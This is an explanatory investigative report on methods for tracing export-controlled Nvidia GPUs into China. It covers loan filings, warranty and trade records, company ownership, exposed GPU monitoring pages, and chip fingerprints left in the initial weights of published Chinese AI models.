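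The 193 servers fall into three groups. Twenty-two were the H800 servers that Dell had sold to Aperia Cloud Services in Singapore. Another 52 were Supermicro servers with H100s or H200s. The other 119 were Gigabyte servers whose configuration Bloomberg could not establish, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

Most of the 119 Gigabyte machines were probably AI servers too, unless the borrower inflated the collateral's value. The papers list all 193 servers at a total of 485 million yuan, an average of 2.5 million yuan each, which is in line with asking prices for H100 servers in 2024. If the Gigabyte machines had been cheap office servers, the other 74 would have had to be worth about 6.5 million yuan each, more than twice the going rate.

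It is also strange that Aperia, a Singapore company, bought H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the links between chips, and a buyer in Singapore could have had the full H100 without a licence. Aperia may have got a discount on unwanted stock. Otherwise, the choice of chip suggests somebody had a Chinese customer in mind from the start. The date of Dell's sale would help decide between these explanations, because Nvidia could ship H800s to China until late October 2023.

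Dell told Bloomberg it had ended sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of "unauthorized diversion concerns", according to Business Today. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. Supermicro did not tell Bloomberg who had bought its 52 servers or when, but said it had sold them in compliance with US export law and not to the Chinese companies at the site. Nvidia declined to comment.

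On 27 November Bloomberg reported two Blackwell systems at the same data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank against equipment that included a GB300 rack. Reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and showed a model name matching Gigabyte's 72-GPU rack. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server in papers for a 90 million yuan loan. It also listed 32 Gigabyte servers with H200s but gave no serial numbers for them.

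Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack, citing company policy, and said it complies with the law. Shanghai Shuoyao said earlier in November that it was a service provider to Megaspeed and that their relationship was "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

The New York Times then used the same method on a larger set of documents. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of pages of filings and found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three companies in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The filings list serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" or "modules" but don't mention Nvidia, so a search for "Nvidia" or "H100" would have missed them. The reporters matched the serial numbers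 with records on the Supermicro and Gigabyte websites. Supermicro said it did not do business with the companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter.

Warranty records also help date a server's arrival in China. Gigabyte's warranties on most of the H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. A warranty normally starts around the first sale, so its start date is roughly the earliest the server could have arrived. If the server was in China when the company pledged it, the loan filing gives the latest date. A server first sold in June 2024 and pledged in Shanghai in January 2025 would have arrived between those dates, when neither chip could lawfully enter China without a licence that Washington was refusing by default. The New York Times says many of the filings predate the December 2025 decision to allow H200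 sales. Servers in the other filings could have been imported under licence if they contain H200s.

Much of this work needs no confidential help, but the link to Singapore does.

| Finding | Basis | Can an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 193 servers pledged in Shanghai | Filings in the credit database | Yes, with access to the database |
| Dell sold 22 of them to Aperia | An unnamed person familiar with the sale | No |
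| GB300 rack | Serial number and a public warranty database | Yes |
| GB200 server | The borrower's description | Only that the description exists |
| Chips in the nearly 400 servers | Serial numbers and the makers' websites | Yes |
| Alice Huang's links to the companies | Company registers, local news reports and unnamed people | Partly |

A serial number in a loan document doesn't prove that the machine is in the data hall, because a dishonest borrower could copy a real number from a photograph or pledge the same server twice. The best reason to believe the loan documents is that banks lent tens of millions of yuan against the equipment and presumably inspected it. Photographs of the labels at the site would remove most of the remaining doubt.

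Reuters was more cautious about a third set of papers from the same central-bank database, which list up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million. According to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, the records do not show whether the servers contained prohibited chips or when they entered China. One deal covered 128 servers with eight GPUs each and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989,000 trillion operations a second. That is about 966 trillion for each of the 1,024 GPUs. The H100, H800 and H200 each perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the H20 is far slower and the B200 more than twice as fast. The servers therefore probably held H100s, H800s or H200s. If they held H800s imported before the 2023 ban, they may have been lawful.

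Tencent's name had appeared in connection with the data centre, but the company told Reuters that it had never owned or operated the site.

These server counts can't be added together because the same companies in Shanghai and Wuhu appear in more than one report, and Reuters warns that its values cover financing arrangements, not necessarily separate purchases. The counts also leave out servers that nobody borrowed against. ServerNews reports that another subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng bought 747 million yuan of unspecified "computing servers" for the site in May and June 2024, more than the value of all 193 pledged machines.

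A search of one business network cannot establish how common such loans are in the rest of China.

### Listed companies and research papers

Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a company listed in Shanghai, bought 28 Blackwell servers from a Chinese supplier for nearly $15 million, according to DNA India. That is about $535,000 each. By late 2026 a Blackwell server cost around $3 million in mainland China, so Lettall probably agreed to its purchase much earlier, when the Financial Times found prices just below $500,000. It is unclear how the supplier got the chips, and Lettall did not respond to questions. Lettall's stock-exchange disclosures had already shown that it guaranteed equipment leases for Century Litong, a server-rental business it owned, and that Century Litong operated at the Yangtze River Delta site. Investigators can use disclosures like these to trace a listed parent's links to a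 subsidiary that publishes little itself.

Other filings give totals that are too broad to be useful. CapitalOnline, a Beijing cloud company, said in February 2025 that it operated more than 20,000 GPUs, 90% of them from Nvidia, according to Mint. The 18,000 or so Nvidia chips could include restricted models, but they could also be gaming cards or chips the company bought before the controls.

Research papers are often more exact, because authors state the hardware so that others can judge or repeat the work. In July 2025, scientists at Chang Guang Satellite Technology published a paper on CGEarthEye, an AI model for analysing images from the company's Jilin-1 satellites. They reported training it on 16 Nvidia A800s, enough for two servers. The US intelligence firm Tesari found the evidence and shared Chinese company filings and news reports with CNBC.

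The paper is good evidence that Chang Guang's scientists used A800s, but not that anyone smuggled them. Nvidia could sell the A800 to commercial customers in China at times during 2022 and 2023, and nobody has established when these chips were bought. Chips from early 2023 would still work in 2025. Nvidia told CNBC that it had not sold the A800 since the 2023 curbs and that its deliveries to China had complied with US rules. The scientists may have rented the machines rather than owned them.

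An early purchase might still have been unlawful because the rules barred exports to military end users. Chang Guang has said in a stock-exchange filing that its image-recognition technology helps build "a global database of key military targets". The purchase date would establish whether the chip was restricted, but an investigator would also have to show that Chang Guang counted as a military end user at the time. A paper naming a B200 would be simpler to interpret, provided the researchers had used the chip in China.

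### Job adverts

A company that won't discuss its chips still has to tell engineers what they will work on when hiring them. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, covers adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

Software names are often the most useful words in such adverts. ByteDance advertised for someone to speed up its system for running language models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and TensorRT-LLM, a library made for Nvidia GPUs. A company would have no reason to hire a TensorRT-LLM specialist to work on Huawei chips, so the researchers concluded that ByteDance still runs models on Nvidia hardware. Another ByteDance advert gave preference to people who knew Ascend and Cambricon, two Chinese families of AI chips, which suggests that the company was at least exploring them. Z.ai said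 in an advert that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips.

Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to train large ones. The adverts don't give chip counts, so they can't show how far a company has moved away from Nvidia. They are also weak evidence of diversion, since the same CUDA skills apply to a lawful H20, a smuggled H100 and a server rented in Johor. The researchers looked for signs of foreign cloud rental and found none, but a programmer working remotely doesn't need to know where the machine is.

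A job advert is more informative if it ties a particular chip to a place. An advert for someone to install or repair B200s at a data centre in Shenzhen would be a strong lead, because that work has to be done on site. Shanghai Shuoyao advertised for engineers to work with H100s and H200s at an address half a kilometre from the Yangtze River Delta site. The engineers could have done some of that work remotely, so the advert could not prove that the chips were nearby. The loan papers later listed Supermicro servers with those chips at the data centre. A company with the same parent as Shuoyao had pledged the servers as collateral.

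## Shipping records and company ownership

The Shanghai loan papers identify individual servers but don't show how the servers got to Shanghai. Shipping records name a sender, a receiver and a date but rarely include a serial number. An analyst can use them to follow a type of product from company to company, but usually can't be sure that two records describe the same unit. The analyst also needs to find out who owns the companies named in the records.

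### What a trade database contains

Cross-border shipments are recorded in bills of lading, which name the sender, the receiver and the goods, and in customs declarations, which add a product code, a value and usually a weight. Some governments release or sell this information, and commercial firms combine it into databases that anyone can search for a fee. *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) describes a Bloomberg investigation that used data from two such firms, ImportGenius and NBD. The company that allegedly shipped the chips was a little-known pharmaceutical business in Mumbai. Investigators don't need to suspect a sender like that in advance, because a search for the product will bring up its name.

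Coverage varies a lot by country. India, Vietnam and Indonesia are fairly well covered, and analysts have also worked with Malaysian records. Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan publish totals for each product but not individual companies' declarations. The United States releases details of cargo that arrives by sea, but AI servers usually travel by air. Analysts can therefore often see only one end of a journey. For example, a consignment from Hanoi to Hong Kong may appear in Vietnamese export data, but no public record would show a truck then taking it to Shenzhen.

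Investigators usually start by searching product descriptions for terms such as "H100" or a part number. Server models are worth searching for too, since the sender may not have named the chip. Customs codes are less precise. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a report on trade flows, gives 8473.30.1180 as the main code for GPUs, but countries share only the first six digits, and 8473.30 covers computer parts in general. Complete servers come under a different heading, 8471.

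Value and weight help narrow the results. In October 2024 Lenovo sold 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or $180,000 each, according to The Wire China. A complete eight-GPU server costs more than its baseboard and weighs about 130 kg, so it should be worth well over $1,000 a kilogram. A shipment of "computer parts" with a similar value per kilogram deserves a closer look. An "H100 baseboard" declared at $5,000 might be undervalued, or might be a bare board without GPUs.

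Once a search finds a likely shipment, the analyst pulls all other records for the sender and the receiver. These help distinguish a company that has shipped circuit boards for ten years and GPUs once from one that first appeared last spring and has shipped only GPUs.

### Joining two records into a route

All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative group that also publishes as INPACT, used trade data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. It reconstructed one route through Vietnam and another through Malaysia.

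In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent eight A100s and then 16 more to ELB International in Hong Kong. Trade data also showed that Vietnam receives A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. Together, these shipments suggest a route from Taiwan through Vietnam to Hong Kong, but the two legs share only a country and a chip model. The Vietnamese company that C4ADS found in 2024 is a stronger link because it appeared in both legs of the route.

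The evidence for the Malaysian route is weaker still. In February and March 2025, a logistics firm called United Despatch Agent sent two consignments by Malaysia Airlines to a company in Chengdu. All Eyes on Wagner could not identify the supplier. It found that an Indian company, Beehive Tech Solutions, had sent A100s to several firms in Malaysia in 2024, and that Indian companies import A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch. However, United Despatch Agent is not among the Malaysian importers it names. The chips may have come from India, or from any other owner of A100s in Malaysia.

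Matching quantities are weaker evidence of a link between two shipments than they seem. Data-centre GPUs commonly come on boards of eight, so unrelated traders will often deal in eights and sixteens. If 16 A100s enter Vietnam in June and 16 leave in July, that could easily be a coincidence. A match of 13 would be more convincing. Close timing is also weak evidence when a GPU model is traded every week.

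A better test is to add up everything a company has imported and exported over a year or two. If nearly all the GPUs it imports leave again within weeks, it is a middleman, even if individual GPUs can't be matched between shipments. If it exports more than it ever imported, it has a supplier who isn't in the data. But if a company imports 200 GPUs and exports 24, those 24 might be from the new shipment or from old stock, and only serial numbers could show which.

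### The 50 shipments

C4ADS's September 2026 report, the largest published search of this kind, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 600 H100s at the price Lenovo charged for baseboards. The actual number of chips may be higher because the shipments included older A100s.

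Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International, are the main recipients, according to Tom's Hardware. Profit New's trade on a single day in March 2025 was worth $8.7 million. That trade appears to be part of the $13.4 million total, in which case it accounts for 65% of it, and the rest comes to less than $5 million over three years. The volumes are therefore too uneven to fit the "consistent pattern" of chip movement that C4ADS describes, though the routes may fit it.

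ELB also received the Vietnamese shipments that All Eyes on Wagner found. The two investigations may therefore include some of the same consignments, so an analyst should not treat them as independent.

The worldwide licensing scheme due to start in May 2025 is a better explanation for the March rush than the tighter controls in April, which Tom's Hardware suggests buyers were trying to get ahead of. The April controls covered the H20, but the A100 and H100 had been closed to China since 2022. The licensing scheme also gave Megaspeed a reason to buy early. *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia more than tripled in March, to almost $2 billion. Profit New's busy day was worth less than half a percent of that total.

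A shipping record that gives only the name of a GPU's silicon die doesn't show whether the product was restricted, though a part number would. Tom's Hardware lists the goods as A100, H100/GH100 and AD102-series GPUs. GH100 is the die in the H100, but Nvidia also uses it in the H20, which it could lawfully sell to China until April 2025. AD102 is the die in the RTX 4090 gaming card and in a slower version made for China.

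Some of the high-value records had no figures for cost, insurance, freight or weight, and some import values were suspiciously round. An importer might leave out a price to avoid attention, but data vendors also lose fields when they merge records from different countries, and a company moving its own goods for repair has no sale price to declare. The gaps make the value-per-kilogram check impossible and are a reason to ask for the original paperwork.

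### Testing and repair

Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so a GPU could be sent there from Taiwan for a legitimate reason. ELB also has a plausible reason to handle GPUs. All Eyes on Wagner cites a press article that describes ELB as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a large electronics manufacturer, and such companies routinely move boards between sites. However, the records would look different under each explanation.

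| Explanation | What the records should contain | How the known shipments compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory testing | New products, which go on to a server assembler or back to Taiwan | Poor fit: the A100 came out in 2020, and these goods went to Hong Kong |
| Repair | A return shipment some weeks later, often with a low or missing value | The missing values fit; return shipments would be strong support |
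| Resale | One-way trips at something like the market price | The concentration among a few buyers fits |

Repair is a serious possibility because China has a large repair trade. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes one company that fixes up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and has a room for 256 servers. At that rate, it could handle as many chips in five or six weeks as C4ADS found in three years. But such a workshop mainly serves customers whose chips broke in China, so a data centre in Malaysia has no obvious reason to send working GPUs there. Traders might still be selling the company broken boards for parts.

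An analyst can test the claim that GPUs were shipped to Hong Kong for repair by searching Vietnamese and Malaysian import records for GPUs coming back. If several years of data contain none, repair is a poor explanation. Even if the repair is real, sending restricted chips to Hong Kong would still need US authorisation.

### Finding the owner

A company register usually gives a company's date of incorporation, address and directors, and in many places its shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the analyst looks that one up too, and continues until the chain reaches a person, a government or a publicly listed company.

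Tracing ownership can depend heavily on small clues, as the Etron case shows. Hong Kong's company register lists ELB as incorporated in 2019. A trade association linked Etron Vietnam to etron-global.com, which has the same page as the Chinese parent's own site. That is decent evidence that the sender in Vietnam and the receiver in Hong Kong belong to one group. ELB's annual return, which anyone can buy from the Hong Kong register, would be better evidence because it should name the company's shareholders.

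All Eyes on Wagner could not find the buyer in Chengdu, Chengdu Huo Feng Technology. Trade records spell Chinese names in Latin letters without tones, and "Huo Feng" could stand for many pairs of characters, so the company may be registered under characters the group did not try. The group noted that the buyer's address is in the same high-tech zone as a Huawei computing centre and suggested that the centre could benefit from the GPUs. This inference is weak, because the zone has many companies and a Huawei centre would probably run Huawei's own chips.

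A shared address is more useful as evidence that two companies are linked when it is an ordinary office, because company formation agents may register hundreds of clients at one address. A shared director is usually better evidence, provided the analyst has checked that the records refer to the same person and not to two people with a common name such as Li Qiang.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

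CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026), produced with help from C4ADS, used corporate filings to trace two of Nvidia's American partners to Chinese parents. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, which became an Nvidia partner by December 2025, ten weeks after its incorporation. It now has "preferred" status, which gives it priority access to advanced chips. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. California's public filings name a company's officers but generally not its shareholders, so such a link is often easier to find in a listed parent's disclosures.

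CBS News also reports that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military university. This may be relevant to counter-intelligence, but it does little to help locate any servers.

In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. The lease is worth almost 200 times Agencia's net income for 2025. According to CBS News, Agencia made its data-centre commitments after Li Qiang became its chairman. He is apparently the same Li Qiang who chairs Yuxing, RiCloud's parent company. That would explain how a whisky importer came to lease servers, but not who will use them. Agencia is listed on Nasdaq, so its filings are a good place to look for a customer large enough to cover the lease payments.

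None of this establishes diversion, and the US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. A sale to a company in San Jose is domestic, whoever owns the buyer. The headquarters test matters when someone exports the servers. If they went to a RiCloud data hall in Taiwan, the recipient would have a Shenzhen parent and the exporter would need a licence. If they went to Agencia, the licence requirement would depend on who owns Agencia. The location of the 300 servers is therefore more important than the educational background of the people involved.

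The second company, Aivres, builds servers with Nvidia chips. It changed its name from Inspur Systems after the US government put its Chinese parent group, Inspur, on the Entity List in March 2023. An analyst who searched a trade database only for "Inspur" would have missed its later shipments. Court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of a Chinese company, IEIT Systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List.

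The New York Times calculated from trade records that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. CBS News says the chips went to Megaspeed, whose ownership is disputed, and to another Malaysian cloud provider, Aolani, and that the two served Alibaba and ByteDance. The Aivres figures overlap with Megaspeed's reported imports, so adding them together would count some shipments twice. IBTimes UK notes that the records do not establish any illegal transfer to China. The headquarters test applies to the receiver, so a Chinese-owned exporter in California can send servers to a Malaysian buyer on the same terms as any other exporter.

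CBS News also followed a link between companies that don't own each other. Prosecutors have charged a California businessman, Greg Lui, with smuggling chips through Malaysia and Singapore, and he has pleaded not guilty. According to the indictment, his company bought 100 H100 servers from an unnamed manufacturer. The website of 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker, lists Lui's company as an authorised partner. 2CRSi could therefore be the unnamed manufacturer, but Lui also claimed a business relationship with Supermicro. 2CRSi says it has received a subpoena about a customer it had reported to the authorities, and nobody has accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing.

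### The racks in Jakarta

Aivres also made a sale that had nearly every sign of smuggling but was reportedly lawful. It sold 32 GB200 racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips in total, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat bought them after Aivres helped it secure a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, as the client. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the arrangement in 2025.

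Secondary accounts disagree about where the racks are. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that they were delivered to "Chinese shores", while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that INF Tech gained access to GPUs operated by a company in Jakarta. Jakarta is much more likely. PC Gamer also reports that export lawyers told the Journal the deal complied with US rules, and they could hardly have said that about Blackwell racks shipped to China without a licence.

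The dates also need checking. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* puts the sale in mid-2024, when Nvidia was not yet shipping these racks in quantity. Either Indosat ordered well ahead or the date is wrong. PC Gamer reports that the racks were installed in October 2025.

The deal involved no onward shipment and came before the licence requirements of November 2026. In a trade database, however, it would look like a shipment from a partly Chinese-owned seller to a country that smugglers use, and further research would turn up a Chinese customer. An analyst who only counted Chinese connections would therefore rank it alongside the smuggling cases. INF Tech told the Journal that it complies with US export controls and does no military research.

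The same deal would need a licence today. Thirty-two GB200 racks come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold in the new rule on remote access. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* reports that the rule also covers tenants whose ultimate parent is in China. Investigators will therefore have to trace the ownership of tenants as well as buyers, and tenants don't appear in shipping records.

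### Where the trail stops

Lenovo's sale of 60 baseboards in October 2024 illustrates what trade databases can miss. Lenovo's compliance team heard that the GPUs were for an American end user, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew the goods from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, according to The Wire China's account of court documents. None of those three places publishes company-level records of air exports, so a database search would probably have found nothing. With eight GPUs on each board, the purchase came to 480 chips, nearly as many as C4ADS found in 50 shipments in total.

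A false description can hide a shipment even where the records are public. The Economist's source on smuggling says that people doctor export papers and mislabel restricted goods, and US prosecutors allege the same in the Operation Gatekeeper case. Some odd descriptions are probably careless mistakes. One of the consignments to Chengdu was labelled as a "Geforce" H100, which doesn't exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand. Someone trying to hide an H100 would surely have left "H100" out of the description, though All Eyes on Wagner saw possible deliberate concealment.

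Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies, make tracing harder because shipping records often name them instead of the real parties. An air shipment may have both a master waybill, which names the forwarders at each end, and a house waybill, which names the actual sender and receiver. If the database has only the master waybill, the sender and receiver it lists are logistics firms. The "notify party", the person to be told when the goods arrive, sometimes reveals who the buyer is.

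TechRider.ro's *Doi cetățeni chinezi din California, acuzați că au transportat ilegal în China*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report, describes a federal agent's affidavit in the case against ALX Solutions, a California company. The agent said that more than 20 of the company's shipments went to forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, and none came from the forwarders. The agent could compare the shipments with the payments, but an outside analyst would have had only the forwarders' names.

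Company registers have a similar gap, because a nominee can hold shares for someone else. The register then correctly lists the legal shareholder but doesn't show who controls the company. Singapore makes companies keep a record of their real controllers, but the public can't see it. The policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Brazil has less strict rules on disclosing who operates a business, which he thinks may be one reason the November 2026 rule singled it out.

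An analyst who suspects that a company's listed owner is a nominee can look for signs that the owner could not have paid for the goods. For example, a 24-year-old might be the sole shareholder of a company importing $50 million of servers. If the company's loan guarantees or lease are public, the people who signed them may be a better guide to who runs it.

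## What exposed servers and published model weights reveal about chips

Shipping records can trace a server only until delivery, but other evidence may become available once it is running. If the operator leaves the server's monitoring page open to the internet, anyone can read which GPUs are inside. If the user publishes an AI model trained on the server, the model file may still contain random numbers in an order that only certain chips produce. Both kinds of evidence identify hardware more reliably than most photographs do, but neither is good evidence of its location.

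### Monitoring pages left open

Operators of AI servers need to know when a GPU overheats or starts to fail. Many use DCGM Exporter, a free Nvidia program that reads each GPU's sensors and puts the results on a page for other software to collect. Thoughtworks' *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* (2025) lists utilisation, temperature, power and error counts among the readings. The exporter's page also gives each GPU's model name and a unique identifier, so the operator can tell which GPU in an eight-GPU server is running hot.

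The page should be on a private network, but it doesn't always require a password, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If the server has a public internet address and no firewall, anyone can open the page like any other website.

The model name comes from Nvidia's driver, which makes it better evidence than a logo on a carton. But it is only text, and someone could set up a decoy with an invented page. A decoy is less likely if the power and temperature readings rise and fall with the workload.

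The identifier differs from the serial number on the label, so an investigator can't look it up in a loan document. Its main use is to avoid counting a GPU twice when it appears at two addresses. It could also reveal a move. If the same identifier appeared at a Malaysian address in March and a Chinese one in September, either the GPU had travelled or its operator had changed the network connection.

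### Lava's count

On 22 October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, said it had found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs through open monitoring pages at internet addresses in China. The counts below come from The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

| GPUs at addresses located in China | Number | Weight as evidence of diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B300 | 32 | Very strong if the location is right |
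| Other Blackwell GPUs, three models | 342 | Depends on the model |
| RTX 4090 gaming cards | 1,156 | Little without a purchase date, since US restrictions began in 2023 |
| RTX 4090D gaming cards | 160 | None: Nvidia made them for China |
| All others | 3,034 | Depends on the model and date |

Thirty-two B300s would fill four eight-GPU servers, which would cost about $2.2 million at the US price of $550,000 each reported by Reuters, and perhaps $12 million at the prices traders in Shenzhen were quoting in November. The other Blackwell GPUs are harder to interpret because the generation also includes gaming and workstation cards, some of which have versions for China. About 86% of the 374 Blackwell GPUs were in groups of eight, which suggests that most were in around 40 servers rather than in home computers.

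The B300s' addresses belonged to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, according to The Information. Lava's post does not name the carrier. Carriers supply addresses to their customers as well as to their own machines, so the servers could belong to any company that buys its internet connection from China Telecom. Tom's Hardware refers to "China Telecom's server racks", but the addresses don't establish who owns the racks.

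The count is weak evidence of how many restricted chips there are in China. Addresses in China accounted for nearly 40% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample of just over 12,000, but the sample covers only GPUs with badly secured monitoring. It probably underrepresents large operators, since a company with 20,000 GPUs is likely to employ someone to configure its firewall. Nvidia did not deny the findings and told Tom's Hardware that they showed smuggling to be "a nonfactor", but a sample limited to badly secured systems can't support that conclusion.

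### Locating an internet address

Regional registries hand out internet addresses in blocks and record who holds each block and in which country. Commercial databases combine these records with information about the route traffic takes to each address and how quickly the device there replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a device whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request is at most 1,000 km away. The databases usually get the country right for home and office connections. They are less accurate for cities and for addresses that hosting companies move between countries.

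Even a perfect database locates only the device that answers, which may be relaying traffic for another machine. Suppose a Chinese company rents four B300 servers in Johor, and its engineers in Shanghai monitor them through a tunnel, an encrypted link that makes the servers reachable through an address in the Shanghai office. The monitoring page then appears at a Chinese address although the GPUs have never left Malaysia. Lava also warned that a proxy or a tunnel, such as a VPN, could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. It said the finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred".

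One company with one tunnel could account for all 32 B300s. Tunnels are a less plausible explanation for all 374 Blackwell GPUs, unless most of them belong to a few operators. The Chinese count could also be too low, because it would miss a server in Shenzhen that is reachable only through a Singapore address.

Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's software can report where a GPU is operating, but only if the customer opts in. Without such a report, an investigator needs another source for the location, such as a lease or a photograph from inside the data hall.

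### Legal and ethical limits

An exposed monitoring page barely counts as open-source intelligence, because reading one may be illegal in some countries. Computer-misuse laws generally depend on whether access was authorised, and countries differ on whether a missing password amounts to permission. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a US appeals court found in 2022 that collecting data from public web pages probably did not break the federal hacking law. But LinkedIn's users had chosen to make their profiles public, whereas operators usually expose monitoring pages by mistake. Researchers in China also have to consider Chinese secrecy and data-security laws.

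Guessing a password or exploiting a software flaw is clearly unacceptable in open-source research. On 8 October, Lava disclosed a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter that let an outsider crash the monitoring. Nvidia has fixed it in a newer version. Anyone who exploited the flaw on a live server to learn more would be attacking that server.

Publishing the addresses would also expose the operators to attack, and most of the nearly 300 organisations in Lava's sample are presumably not suspected of anything. A careful researcher records only what is needed to identify the GPUs, and warns the operator or Nvidia before publishing. But outsiders can't check a finding when the addresses are secret.

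### The claims about DeepSeek

Published model weights don't have this problem, because anyone can download them. An argument about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had depended on unnamed sources until its published weights became important evidence.

The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. Its sources described data centres abroad that were dismantled once inspectors had seen the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* said Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched. The Alliance for American Manufacturing noted that a Trump administration official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells.

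In July 2026 the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, made a similar allegation about Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. He said Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

None of these accusers published technical evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published some on 12 November 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* concludes that four Chinese companies created six recent models on Blackwell hardware.

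### How random numbers identify a chip

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before training, developers set most of them to small pseudorandom numbers, which look random but which a formula computes from a single number called the seed. Anyone who runs the same software with the same seed and settings gets the same numbers.

Many developers use PyTorch, a free software framework. On a GPU, PyTorch divides the work among threads that run in parallel, and each thread generates its own sequence of numbers. Thread 1 fills the first position in a table of weights, thread 2 fills the second, and so on. After every thread has placed one number, thread 1 places its second number in the next free position.

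According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, the number of threads for a large table is the number of processing units on the GPU multiplied by the number of threads each unit can run at once (2,048 for Hopper and Blackwell).

$$\text{threads} = \text{processing units} \times 2{,}048$$

The table shows where this puts the numbers.

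| Chips | Processing units | Threads | Position of thread 1's second number | Thread that fills position 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 | 188,992 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 | 90,688 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 | 66,112 |

With the same seed, position 1,000,000 therefore gets a different number on each of the three groups of chips. The first 270,336 positions can't distinguish the groups, because every thread there is placing its first number and the result is the same on all three. This hardly matters in practice, as DeepSeek-V3, the company's December 2024 model, shows. Each row of its vocabulary table has 7,168 numbers, so if one GPU fills the whole table, the Hopper and Blackwell layouts diverge in the 38th of about 129,000 rows.

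An investigator tries seeds and thread counts until the generated numbers match those in the published file. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the finding depends entirely on the thread count. Other hardware could in principle produce the same counts, but Nvidia's recent gaming cards can't, because they run 1,536 threads per unit and neither count (303,104 or 311,296) is a multiple of 1,536.

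The method can't distinguish between chips with the same number of units. An H800 that Nvidia sold legally to China in early 2023 gives the same reading as a smuggled H100, so a Hopper result is weak evidence of diversion.

### Why training leaves some values alone

Training overwrites most of a model's starting values. The model has a row of numbers for every word, word fragment or symbol in its vocabulary. Developers often reserve symbols for later use, so some may never appear in the training data. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that the rows for these unseen symbols can keep their starting values.

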